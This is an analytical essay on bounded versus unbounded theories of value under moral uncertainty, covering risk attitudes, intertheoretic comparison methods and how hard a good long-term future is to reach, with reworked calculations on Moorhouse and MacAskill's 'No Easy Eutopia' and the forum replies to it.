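With k = 1, the bound doesn't protect anyone who has realistic doubt about it. With k = 10⁻²⁰, where the two views match at the best feasible future, it protects almost everyone who leans towards it. In the middle column, someone with 1% credence in the linear view refuses the 0.001% gamble, but gives up the utopia for a gamble with a 1% chance of a best feasible future and a 99% chance of extinction.

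## 2024: Unbounded value with a bounded attitude to risk

Someone who gives any credence to the linear view can't rely on a ceiling on value to keep her from long shots. She could instead accept that value may have no ceiling and limit her attitude to risk. On this hybrid position, a future ten times as large and equally well run is ten times as good, but a person choosing under uncertainty maximises a bounded function of goodness instead of goodness itself. In 2024, Baker found this position a plausible answer to fanaticism, though he raised two objections.

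The position separates how good an outcome is from the utility it is given in decisions under risk, a distinction that expected choiceworthiness blurs. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson imagines a choice about how to donate $50. The money could pay for surgery that cures one person of trachoma, an eye infection that causes blindness, or for lobbying with a one in 100 chance of curing 101 people. Expected value theory multiplies the number of cures by their probability, so the lobbying is better, by 1.01 expected cures to 1. Orthodox expected utility theory lets the donor first convert goodness into utility, using any increasing function that fits her attitude to risk. If curing 101 people has only 50 times the utility of curing one, the lobbying has half the expected utility of the surgery, so the surgery is better. She can accept this and still believe that the 101st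 cure does as much good as the first.

A hybrid of unbounded value and a bounded attitude to risk requires a measure of goodness that doesn't come from gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill's break-even chance already includes any attitude to risk, so by their definition someone who is certain that goodness is linear but maximises a bounded function of it holds a bounded view. Beckstead and Thomas note that some philosophers think it is at best ambiguous how much better one outcome is than another until gambles settle it. Wilkinson accepts that expected value theory makes little sense without an independent measure. The best candidate is a count of cures, equally happy lives or equally well-used resources. Even if the hybrid and the bounded view are equivalent for someone certain of the linear view, they differ for someone who is unsure, because the hybrid limits the stakes of every theory at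 once.

### Where the curve bends

Let V be the goodness of an outcome, in units where a civilisation of size s has a value of 1 on the linear view (s being the saturation scale of the bounded view). Let

U(V) = 1 − exp(−V/K),

where K is the amount of goodness at which utility begins to level off. Suppose a person has equal credence in the bounded and linear views, and matches them at small gains, so that k = 1. With K = 1, a common-sense utopia has a utility of 0.55 on the bounded view and 0.80 on the linear one, an average of 0.67. A best feasible future has utilities of 0.63 and 1, an average of 0.82. The utopia's break-even chance is therefore about 0.83. When she maximised expected choiceworthiness with the same credences and scale, it was 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰.

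With K = 10²⁰, the curve is nearly straight for all but the largest futures, and the break-even chance falls to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The utopia counts as mostly-great only if K is below about 3, so utility must start levelling off at no more than about twice the size of the utopia. The linear view gives no reason to choose such a K. The best reason for a low K is the same intuition that supports a low saturation scale, so the reasons for distrusting that intuition apply here too.

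Wilkinson assumes that the relevant attitude to risk is the chooser's own, but allows that one attitude might be objectively correct. If the chooser's own attitude is the relevant one, two people with identical moral beliefs can have break-even chances that differ by a factor of 10¹⁹ without either making a mistake. If one attitude is objectively correct, K is another unknown.

A low K limits every theory at once, including amplified ones, whereas a ceiling within one theory limits only that theory. Someone who holds the bounded view, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a view on which value levels off at the size of a galaxy, has a break-even chance of only 0.00016 if she maximises expected choiceworthiness with the two views matched at small gains. With K = 1, her break-even chance is 0.87, almost exactly what it would be if she ignored the second view.

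Baker illustrates this with a moderate theory that assigns two options values of 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory that assigns them 5 and a million. With a credence of only one in 100,000 in the fanatical theory, the second option has the higher expected choiceworthiness, at about 15 to 10. He then applies the function 100·tanh(x/100) to each value before taking the expectation. This function is close to x for small values and stays between −100 and 100. The first option now scores higher, at 9.97 to about 5, and would do so even if the fanatical theory assigned the second option infinite value.

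### Before or after averaging

The calculation above applied U to the goodness of each possible outcome on each theory. A person could instead average goodness across the theories first and apply U to the result. Baker takes a third approach and applies U to the choiceworthiness each theory assigns to an option. On the kind of utilitarianism he discusses, an option's choiceworthiness is its expected goodness, so the theory has already averaged over chances before U is applied. The table shows how the utopia's break-even chance depends on where U is applied, with equal credence in the theories and k = 1.

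| K | U applied to each outcome on each theory | U applied to each theory's expected value | U applied to the credence-weighted total in each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.11 |
| 5 × 10⁹ (about a galaxy) | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Applying U to expected values gives the least protection against long shots. On the linear view, a 0.001% chance of a best feasible future has an expected value of 10¹⁵, and U gives that value almost the maximum utility even with K = 1. Someone with more than about 73% credence in the linear view would give up the utopia for that chance.

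Applying U to the total protects her against long shots but not against swamping. Suppose she must choose between two uses of resources, both certain to succeed. The first is worth 0.8 on the bounded view and nothing on the linear view, and the second is worth nothing on the bounded view and 10²⁰ on the linear view. With 1% credence in the linear view, the totals are 0.79 and 10¹⁸. U always rises with goodness, so she chooses the second use whatever K is. If she instead applies U within each theory and sets K at 1, the scores are 0.55 and 0.01, and she chooses the first.

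Working with the total means being cautious about factual risk but neutral about moral risk. MacAskill and Ord's case for treating both kinds of uncertainty alike counts against this difference. It is better to apply U to each outcome on each theory, which treats a failed gamble and a mistaken theory as the same kind of bad luck. The drawback is that she takes from each theory only its account of goodness and overrides any claim that people ought to maximise expected goodness.

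### How much a person would want it

Makins limits the influence of high-stakes theories without mentioning risk. He scores options by how much a person would want them if a theory were true. In his example, a lottery winner has 40% credence in a view on which giving to the charity Malaria Consortium scores 1,000 and giving to her family scores 10. She has 60% credence in a view on which the charity scores 40 and her family 60. By expected choiceworthiness, the charity wins by 424 to 40. Suppose her desire to give to the charity would have a strength of only 30 if the first view were true, and her other desires match the scores. Then her family wins by 40 to 36.

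He defends this by drawing on a debate between Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They disagree about what preferences are, but both think people reach the ranking they act on through some compromise between self-interest and moral commitment. Makins adds that the method works for theories that give no scores, such as the Ten Commandments, because a person can still imagine that such a theory is true and ask what she would want.

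So desires can be bounded even if the theory is not. In the earlier case, someone wants a best feasible future only ten times as much as a common-sense utopia, supposing that the linear view is true. If her other desires match the values with k = 1, the utopia's break-even chance at equal credence is 2.4/17, or about 0.14. If her desires instead follow the curve U, the proposal gives the same numbers as applying U to each theory's value of each outcome, and K is a fact about her psychology.

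Makins discusses an objection from motivational internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. His proposal works if they provide only some motivation, because other considerations can still outweigh it, but swamping returns if the motivation is overriding. He replies that anyone who believes it is overriding should find it appropriate for a high-stakes theory to settle what she does. But she might accept that the linear view would override everything else if she judged it true, and still object to letting it determine her choices when she is 99% sure that it's false.

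Makins also says in a note that bounded utilities might stop swamping, but that they raise contested issues which his proposal avoids. It avoids them only in part, because the dilemma about tiny probabilities applies to any transitive ranking of gambles, including one based on desire. The agent's desires must therefore be either reckless or timid. His proposal does change the kind of criticism she faces, since he grants that her preferences might be morally wrong and claims only that they aren't instrumentally irrational.

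### Refusing something much better

With K = 1, someone certain of the linear view would choose a guaranteed civilisation of 10s over a 99.99% chance of a best feasible future. On a bounded view, the explanation for this choice is that the larger future is hardly any better. Beckstead and Thomas observe that it would be strange to say that a much better outcome couldn't justify a slight increase in risk. Someone who holds the hybrid position has to say this, because she believes the larger future is 10¹⁹ times as good and still won't accept a one in 10,000 chance of losing what she has.

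Baker makes a related objection. Suppose one theory, with 49% credence, puts 100,000 at stake in favor of one option, and another, with 51%, puts 10,000 at stake in favor of the other. Intuitively, the theory with ten times as much at stake should prevail, but his function gives both stakes a value of practically 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49. A higher limit would fix this case, but the problem would return for theories with still higher stakes.

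A bound on the negative side has worse results. Suppose a life of agony has a value of −1. Under Baker's function, a person would prefer a 99% chance of a billion such lives and a 1% chance of none to a guaranteed thousand. She could avoid this by dropping the lower bound, but then low-probability theories about vast suffering would dominate her choices.

A defender can say that every rule in this area gives up something, and that people who refuse to gamble with civilisation aren't confused about how good a larger one would be. Critics can reply that caution should then be moderate, and that moderate caution doesn't help much, as the figures for K = 10 suggest.

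### Distant value and zero points

If U applies to all the good in the universe, a person's choices can depend on distant events even though goodness is additive. The same is true of bounded views that cap the value of the whole universe. The exponential curve avoids part of this problem, because background value that is known for certain doesn't change the curve's ranking of gambles.

But that holds only within one theory. Suppose K = 100 and the universe already contains good worth 1,000 on the linear view. This background good divides every difference in utility on the linear view by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the bounded view's ceiling covers only what humanity adds, its differences don't shrink at all. With equal credence in the two views, the utopia's break-even chance then rises from 0.024 to 0.80, purely because of good that exists whatever anyone does.

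The underlying problem is that the hybrid position depends on where each theory's scale has its zero. Under expected choiceworthiness, the person needs only an exchange rate between the theories. Under the hybrid position, she also needs a shared zero, which is no easier to specify. She could apply U only to the difference humanity makes, but that violates stochastic dominance, just as a ceiling on humanity's contribution does.

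### What is best for each person

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 creates another conflict. The theorem assumes that each person's good and the overall good both satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, and that two prospects are equally good overall whenever they are equally good for everyone. The overall good must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, so it cannot be a curved function of the total.

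For example, suppose a million people each have a 50% chance of living, and the total good is 10K if all of them live. Either a single coin decides for everyone, or each person has her own coin. Each person's prospects are the same either way. The expected utility is 0.5 with a single coin and about 0.993 with separate coins, because it is then almost certain that about half will live. On the hybrid position, separate coins are nearly twice as good, although they aren't better for anyone.

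A defender might welcome this result, since many people think it much worse to risk everyone dying together. But if extinction is bad beyond the loss of each life, then goodness is not linear in lives. If extinction is no worse than that, the defender needs some other reason to care how the risks are correlated, even though none of the people at risk has a reason to care.

She can also attack the principles. Russell's result that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance is one reason not to treat such principles as beyond question. Baker, who accepts that one person's well-being matters independently of everyone else's, cites an objection by Zachary Goodsell to a related principle, based on a lottery with infinite expected value. These replies work only if such lotteries are possible, and they do little to justify preferring separate coins for a million people.

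### Changing the weight of probabilities

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion leaves utility linear and changes the weight of the probabilities. For an option L whose possible utilities, from lowest to highest, are u₁ to uₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + Σ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁) · r(P(L ≥ uⱼ)),

where the sum runs from j = 2 to n, and r turns a probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The formula starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 units is worth 2.5.

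With equal credence in the two views and k = 1, this function gives the utopia a break-even chance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With r(p) = p⁴, the break-even chance is about 0.002%, so she narrowly refuses the opening gamble's 0.001% chance. For the utopia to count as mostly-great, the exponent has to be about 34. But someone with that attitude to risk would rather save 72 people for certain than take a 99% chance of saving 100, which almost everyone would consider far too cautious.

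Baker puts the general problem as a dilemma. If r gives some weight to every positive probability, a theory with high enough stakes will dominate however little credence it has. If r reduces small probabilities to zero, it treats a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as a guaranteed penny. Ignoring small chances also has other known problems, including circular rankings.

Both kinds of risk aversion may also make little difference in practice. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action, and that Buchak's theory then recommends almost the same choices as expected utility theory. Wilkinson applies a version of this argument to the trachoma charities. If the donor makes the choice 10,000 times and her utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of cures, always choosing the lobbying has slightly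 higher expected utility than always choosing the surgery (9.22 versus 9.21).

However, he proves that the convergence has exceptions. A person with an exponential curve like U ranks the repeated options exactly as she ranks the single ones, however many times she chooses. People with other curves can also depart from expected value when a decision is rare and its stakes are high enough. His examples include Harry Truman's decision about the atomic bomb and Norman Borlaug's decision to research new kinds of wheat. A choice that risks humanity's whole future is also rare and high-stakes, so the long-run argument is a weak objection to being cautious about it.

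### Being unsure about risk

Someone who takes her doubts about morality seriously should also be unsure whether to be cautious about goodness, and how cautious to be. Baker thinks this is the special difficulty for the hybrid position. In his example with the moderate and fanatical theories, the two options score 10 and 15 on expected choiceworthiness, and 9.97 and 5 on the bounded function. If she is unsure which rule is right, she has to weigh these scores against each other, and there is no accepted theory of how to do that. As the fanatical theory's stakes grow, the second option's score on expected choiceworthiness rises without limit, while its score on the bounded function hardly changes.

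A little doubt about the bounded attitude to risk can be enough to undo its effect. Suppose she has equal credence in the bounded and linear views, 99% credence in the curve with K = 1, and 1% credence that she should be neutral about risk. If she averages the two risk rules' scores, matching them at small gains, the utopia's break-even chance falls from 0.83 to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If she matches them at a best feasible future, it stays at about 0.82. She therefore faces the exchange-rate problem again, now between attitudes to risk instead of theories of value.

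Uncertainty about K has the same effect. Suppose she is certain that some version of the curve is right but is evenly split between K = 1 and K = 10²⁰. The break-even chance is 0.60 if both versions have the same maximum, and about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ if they agree about small gains. She could be cautious about this kind of risk as well by applying another bounded function to the scores of the rules, but she could then be unsure where that function should level off, and so on without end.

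One reply stops the regress by denying that there is any rule for choosing under uncertainty about decision theory. On this view, which Baker calls hard externalism, people should follow the true decision theory, and it is bad luck if they don't know which it is. He outlines a defence of the hybrid position that combines hard externalism with three other claims: that the question of what to do under moral uncertainty is one of practical rationality, that a single decision theory covers both facts and morality, and that this theory isn't fanatical.

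The defence is consistent, but its defenders need to explain why externalism would be true about decision theory and false about morality. If a person's doubts about whether value is bounded should affect her choices, it's hard to see why her doubts about K should not. Baker also notes that MacAskill and four co-authors argued in 2021 that people should sometimes follow a decision theory with much higher stakes even if they have more credence in its rival. That reasoning favours the risk-neutral rule here. A defender could answer that the two rules' scores have no common unit, so neither has higher stakes. But the defender would then have to explain why the bounded and linear views can be compared, since the hybrid position relies on an exchange rate between them.

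## 2025 and 2026: What the mixture implies for how hard a good future is to reach

In *No Easy Eutopia*, published in August 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what uncertainty between bounded and linear views means for how hard it is to reach a good future.

Before considering moral uncertainty, they argue that nearly every plausible view is fussy on its own. On a linear view, a mostly-great future must use most of the reachable resources in very specific ways. They treat views that cap the value of the whole universe as linear in practice. The remaining views set a low cap on the value humanity adds, and whether they are easygoing depends on how they count suffering and other bads.

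### Adding goods and bads

A bounded view can combine goods and bads in two ways. Under joint aggregation, we subtract the bads from the goods and apply the curve to the difference. Under separate aggregation, we apply the curve to each total and add the results. Suppose we use the curve from the running example, with its mirror image for bads, and let *s* be the saturation scale. A civilisation with 10*s* of goods and 1*s* of bads is worth 0.9999 under joint aggregation but only 0.37 under separate aggregation. One with 5*s* of goods and no bads is worth 0.99 under both.

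Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural, and it makes a view extremely fussy. They imagine a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars within reach and uses about one star system's worth of its resources, or one part in 10²², badly. If one star system of good is more than halfway to the ceiling, then one star system of bad is more than halfway to the floor, and the total falls below 0.5. The same fraction of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent.

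Joint aggregation avoids this but has a problem called scale tipping. Suppose the misery in a million galaxies exactly cancels the happiness in several million others, so the future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the future mostly-great, and it is hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that value has a meaningful floor. On separate aggregation, once a world is close to its floor, a little extra happiness would justify any amount of further suffering. But without a floor, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and extinction may then look better than survival (unless aliens would settle our part of the universe instead and do worse). They find it strange that the most plausible easygoing view is also unusually likely to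 favour extinction.

### Three views and four futures

Their illustration of moral uncertainty gives equal credence to the unbounded view, the asymmetric view (bounded only above) and the symmetric view (bounded above and below). The two bounded views have the same upper bound, and the asymmetric view aggregates goods and bads jointly.

| Future | Unbounded view | Symmetric view | Asymmetric view |
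|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Most of these numbers are placeholders. The 0.0001 stands for any tiny positive value, and the −10,000 for anything far below −1,000.

Averaging the columns gives the utopia a value of 0.533, although Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is as good as a 54% chance of a best feasible future. The utopia counts as mostly-great only because the columns give every view the same 0 and 1, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "an entirely arbitrary choice".

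### One choice under five methods

A choice between a safety-focused and an upside-focused option shows how much the method matters. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of leading to a near-best future, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of leading to a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

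Matching the views at extinction and at the best feasible future strongly favours safety. Comparing the views two at a time, in a pairwise chain, strongly favours the upside. Giving all three views the same variance makes the options nearly equal, with safety slightly ahead.

The table below reworks the comparison, treating the near-best future as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst. To make the methods comparable, it scales each mixture so that extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. It also includes two more methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill list. They reject both, along with matching at extinction and the best future, because these methods make the exchange rate depend on the size of the universe.

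| What the views have in common | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Upside-focused, with extinction in place of dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 | 0.70 |
| Gap between the worst future and the best | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Variance | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise chain | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

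The variance row above needs a probability for each future. Moorhouse and MacAskill give their own assumptions in a linked spreadsheet that readers can change. The row uses 20% for extinction, 1% for the best feasible future, 0.04% for the worst and the remainder for the utopia, because these figures also put safety narrowly ahead.

### How the dystopia drives the results

The last column replaces the 10% chance of dystopia with a 10% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option is then simply a 70% chance of a best feasible future. It is worth 0.70 on every view, and therefore in every mixture, and it beats the safety-focused option under all five methods. The methods disagree in the original example only because of the dystopia.

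When the views match at extinction and the best future, switching from the safety-focused option to the upside-focused one gains 0.55 on the unbounded view, loses 0.17 on the symmetric view and loses 1,000 on the asymmetric view. The asymmetric view swamps the others even though it has an upper bound. Matching the views at the best feasible future stopped the linear view from dominating, but it doesn't stop a view on which bads count without limit from doing so. If she had only 1% credence in the asymmetric view and split the rest equally, the upside-focused option would still be worth −9.4. She would choose that option only if her credence in the asymmetric view were below about 0.02%.

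The figure of −10,000 is far more extreme than necessary for this result. Safety is the better choice as long as, on the asymmetric view, the worst future is more than about 3.1 times as bad as the best future is good. With −10,000, about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dystopia is enough to make safety the better choice, if it replaces an equal chance of extinction. If the worst future instead scales with resources as the linear view's best future does, and humanity could use 10²⁰ s, the figure would be around −10²⁰, and a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of dystopia would be enough.

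Under the pairwise chain, the worst future is equally bad on the unbounded and asymmetric views, while the best future is 10,000 times as good on the unbounded view as on the other two, so large gains can offset large losses. Even if the upside-focused option had a 30% chance of dystopia and no chance of ordinary extinction, it would still be better than the safety-focused one. Under the chain, a one-in-three chance of the worst future would make an otherwise certain best future no better than extinction. If the views instead match at extinction and the best future, a chance of about one in 3,300 would be enough.

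The near-tie under variance is much less stable. This table changes the assumed chance of the worst feasible future, adjusts the chance of utopia to compensate, and keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of the worst feasible future | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 0.04% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.01% | 0.22 | −0.16 |

The rarer the worst future is, the smaller the asymmetric view's variance and the more the method scales that view up. As a result, a person who comes to think dystopia less likely becomes more reluctant to risk it at fixed odds. When the worst future has a 0.04% chance, the unbounded view favors the upside-focused option by 5.4 standard deviations and the asymmetric view favors the safety-focused one by 5.0. The symmetric view decides the result, although it separates the options by only 0.5. The options are therefore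 "nearly level" only because two strong, opposite verdicts happen to almost cancel. The probability of the best future also matters. If the best and worst futures each have a 0.01% chance, the upside-focused option is almost six times as good as the safety-focused one.

### Does the method still matter without dystopia?

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that plausible methods disagree about which options are best. Their example supports this only because it includes a dystopia, but the methods also disagree without one if the upside-focused option is less likely to succeed. Suppose that option has a 40% chance of a best feasible future and otherwise leads to extinction. It is then worth 0.40 under every method. Safety wins at 0.53 if the views match at extinction and the best future, and wins narrowly, at 0.41, under the two methods that use the worst future. The upside-focused option wins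 under variance and under the chain.

Their conclusion therefore survives for a range of gambles. If a gamble offers a chance of between about 5% and 53% of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, the methods conflict. Below 5% they all favour safety, and above 53% they all favour the gamble.

Removing bads from the problem would also undermine the chain. Its first link relies on the unbounded and asymmetric views agreeing about suffering, and without suffering the two bounded views are identical. A person could still make the comparison by imagining suffering that will never happen, but the value she gave to good futures would then depend on how the views treat cases that play no part in her choice.

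### Are fair mixtures always fussy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also conclude that the fairest mixtures of bounded and unbounded views are fussy. They consider equal variance the most plausible statistical method and the pairwise chain the most plausible non-statistical one. Under both methods, they say, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view.

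A larger gap isn't enough to make a mixture fussy, because that also depends on credence. Let c be the credence in the unbounded view, and let h be the number of times larger its gap is than the gap on the bounded views, taking both bounded views' gaps to be equal. The utopia is then worth

0.8(1 − c) / (1 − c + c·h),

leaving out its tiny value on the unbounded view. This is more than 0.5 only if h is less than 0.6(1 − c)/c.

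| Credence in the unbounded view | The utopia is mostly-great if the unbounded gap is less than |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times the bounded gap |
| 10% | 5.4 times |
| 1% | 59 times |
| 0.01% | 6,000 times |

In the paper's example, she has a third of her credence in each view, so almost any excess makes the mixture fussy and the conclusion nearly follows. The chain makes the gap 10,000 times larger, which is enough to make the mixture fussy at any credence in the unbounded view above about 0.006%. The result is much weaker for variance, because with the probabilities used above, the gap on the unbounded view is only about three times the gap on the symmetric view. If she had 5% credence in the unbounded view and split the rest equally between the bounded ones, the utopia would be worth 0.60 and count as mostly-great.

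Variance doesn't always give the unbounded view the larger gap either. If we leave out dystopia and keep the utopia at 0.8, the unbounded view has the larger gap only when the best future is less than two-thirds as likely as extinction. Someone who puts extinction at 2% and the best future at 5% would find about 1.8 times as much at stake on the bounded view. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, a one-in-10,000 event, so this exception rarely applies.

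What counts as "fairest" is also open to dispute. Gustafsson's objection to variance normalisation applies when a person sets a new exchange rate for each choice. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid it by asking for one rate across all decisions, but that rate depends on a prior that nobody knows how to choose. The chain needs no prior, but one objection to its first link is that a person could just as well match the two views at the ceiling.

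The rest of the essay contains a better argument for their conclusion, one that doesn't depend on stakes. The illustration gives two-thirds of the credence to low-ceiling views with joint aggregation, the only kind they count as easygoing, but they also argue that such views are a narrow slice of the possibilities and not very plausible. The most generous method for the utopia matches the views at extinction and the best future. Even then, a person's mixture is easygoing only if at least 62.5% of her credence is in views that value the utopia at 0.8. Anyone who accepts their case against easygoing views will have much less credence in them than that, so her mixture will be fussy under all five methods.

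This argument is only as strong as the case against easygoing views. Part of that case is the claim that a view with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe is linear in practice, which is true for some curves but not for the exponential one. The case also relies on separate aggregation of goods and bads. One of the essay's readers, OscarD, found this quite implausible because it is hard to say whether to add them up by moments, whole lives or galaxies.

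A mixture can be classed as "fussy" even if it only just misses the threshold. In these examples, nearly every future in which humanity survives is a common-sense utopia. A mixture that values the utopia at 0.51 therefore counts almost all of those futures as mostly-great, while one that values it at 0.49 counts hardly any. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge there is nothing magical about the halfway mark.

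### Replies on the forums

As of early October 2026, few published responses to the essay had addressed its treatment of moral uncertainty, and the closest discussion was in a comment thread. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) summarised the essay for the Effective Altruism Forum a few days after it came out (finm is Moorhouse's username).

In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman criticised the essay's simple model, in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the expected value is 1/32 of the maximum. Getting one factor perfectly right would raise this to 1/16. With a hundred factors, the same success would add less than one part in 10³⁰ of the maximum. Shulman therefore thought that most of the value at stake is in worlds where things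 tend to go well without intervention, and that preventing a catastrophe in those worlds matters more than improving worlds where a good outcome is fragile.

MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors, and gave two reasons why a good future might be easy to reach. People may converge on the correct moral view, and on this point he accepted Shulman's argument. The correct view may also have a low ceiling on value. In that case, he wrote, we have to compare stakes between theories, and treating the distance from 0 to 100% as equal on all of them would be "a big mistake". Under the pairwise chain, for example, one percentage point of the best feasible future's value on the unbounded view is worth 100 times as much as all of its value on a bounded view.

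MacAskill is right that writing both scales from 0 to 1 gives no reason to think the stakes are equal. But his reply is firmer than the essay, which draws no strong conclusion about such comparisons. Someone who thinks the two views have no true exchange rate could still give the best future the same value on both, as a way of sharing influence between them, and Shulman's argument would then apply to bounded views too.

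OscarD proposed a variable value view, which multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off if the average is positive but stays linear if it is negative. This avoids scale tipping, because adding one more happy star system to millions of galaxies barely changes either the average or the number of people. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version of this view. MacAskill thought that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation, and that it would have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, or else be linear in practice. OscarD accepted these as important weaknesses. Since the view limits how good a future can be but not how bad, it would replace the asymmetric view in the table and swamp the others in the same way.

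He also asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, beyond the point where the scale reaches 1. MacAskill's answer dealt with a different part of the comment. This is a good question because, on the unbounded view, a future above the 99.99th percentile can be worth far more than 1. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a future a billion times as good as the best feasible one. If the unbounded view has a third of the credence and the views are matched at the best feasible future, that chance alone would add about 333 to the value of the mixture, as much as the dystopia subtracted.

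MacAskill also quoted a passage about his own preferences from *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series. He thinks that, after reflection, he is more likely to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge in their values. If they would not, he expects his preferences to be closer to common sense, and he thinks less is at stake. As in the chain, more is at stake when value keeps growing with scale, but MacAskill reaches this conclusion by imagining what he would want, much as Makins recommends.

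*How hard to achieve is eutopia*, the copy of the summary on the forum LessWrong, drew a more practical doubt from a reader who works on AI alignment. The reader thought the answers would hardly change what anyone should do now, since most of them call for the same efforts. The reply was that the questions do matter, although the work is exploratory and it isn't yet clear how much anyone can do about them.

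### Negative futures and the missing mood

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post about the whole series, objects that the model of multiplied factors can't produce a future worse than extinction. Humanity might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or fail to give moral consideration to digital beings, and giving it more power could then do harm. The objection is right about the model, but it doesn't apply to the treatment of moral uncertainty, where the worst feasible future has a large effect on the results.

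In April 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week on the essays, which Tremlett (2026) introduced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that the series left negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures very unlikely or unimportant. An essay about how to make good futures better can leave out dystopia, but a rule for acting under moral uncertainty has to include it, and including it can reverse the advice on which of the two strategies to choose.

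Moorhouse also warned of a "missing mood" in measuring every future as a fraction of the best feasible one. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than the world has ever had, though the fraction may make it sound barren. The same caution applies to break-even chances. A value of 0.00026 for the utopia means that a person should prefer a small chance of something vast to it, but it doesn't measure how good life in the utopia would be.

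Another participant agreed that most plausible theories are fussy but asked why anyone should aim at the narrow target. They argued that, since Moorhouse and MacAskill are pessimistic about hitting it, steady improvements to present society might do more good, and that aiming for the best future might be a kind of fanaticism. That charge fits someone who uses the pairwise chain, since on that scale a 1% chance of a best feasible future is worth about 38 times as much as a guaranteed utopia. If the views are instead matched at extinction and the best future, the same chance is worth about a fiftieth of the utopia, so there is little reason to pursue it at the utopia's expense.

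### Survival or a better future

Forethought, the research organisation that published *No Easy Eutopia*, released *Beyond Existential Risk* in 2026. The paper argues against Bostrom's rule that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. That rule would make sense if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some specific, very high value, an assumption the paper calls Dichotomy. A low ceiling on value is one possible reason to believe Dichotomy, since most futures in which humanity survives would then be close to the ceiling. The paper rejects this reason and argues more generally that Dichotomy isn't robust to moral uncertainty.

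The three-view example shows why. The paper separates an action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, from its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Suppose humanity will reach a common-sense utopia if it survives. An action could move one percentage point of probability either from extinction to the utopia or from the utopia to a best feasible future. The table gives the value of each shift, with a best feasible future worth 1.

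| Value function | From extinction to the utopia | From the utopia to the best future |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric view alone | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Three views, matched at extinction and the best future | 0.0053 | 0.0047 |
| Three views, equal variance | 0.0019 | 0.0081 |
| Three views, pairwise chain | 0.0000026 | 0.01 |

Someone certain of the symmetric view would consider survival four times as important as improving the future. If she gives a third of her credence to the unbounded view, the two become almost equally important, even on the scale most favorable to the utopia. On that scale the utopia is worth 0.53, about halfway between the two clusters that Dichotomy requires. Under the chain, improving the future is about 3,800 times as important as survival. These figures assume that both kinds of action are equally easy and carry no risk of dystopia.

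### A new view on which value levels off

The bounded views in the essay's illustration may not be the ones people eventually find most convincing. In April 2026, MacAskill set out a new population axiology, developed with Tarsney, in Forethought's *The Saturation View*, and described the draft as a first stab. The newsletter version lists the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism among the motivations for the view.

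Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which is critical of the theory, describes it as starting from a map of all possible kinds of experience. Each life lights up a region of the map. The first lives in a region add a lot of brightness, and further lives of the same kind add less and less until the region reaches a limit.

If the map as a whole can hold only a limited amount of value, the view is bounded, and the scale at which it saturates depends on how many kinds of good life there are. The utopia's value of 0.8 would then need a new defence, because a hundred billion people at a time might fill only a small part of the map, even if they lived in many different cultures. If the utopia's value on such a view were 0.3, it would fall short of mostly-great whatever the exchange rate with the unbounded view. The view would then be fussy because it requires variety, which a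 civilisation could provide with far fewer resources than a linear view demands.
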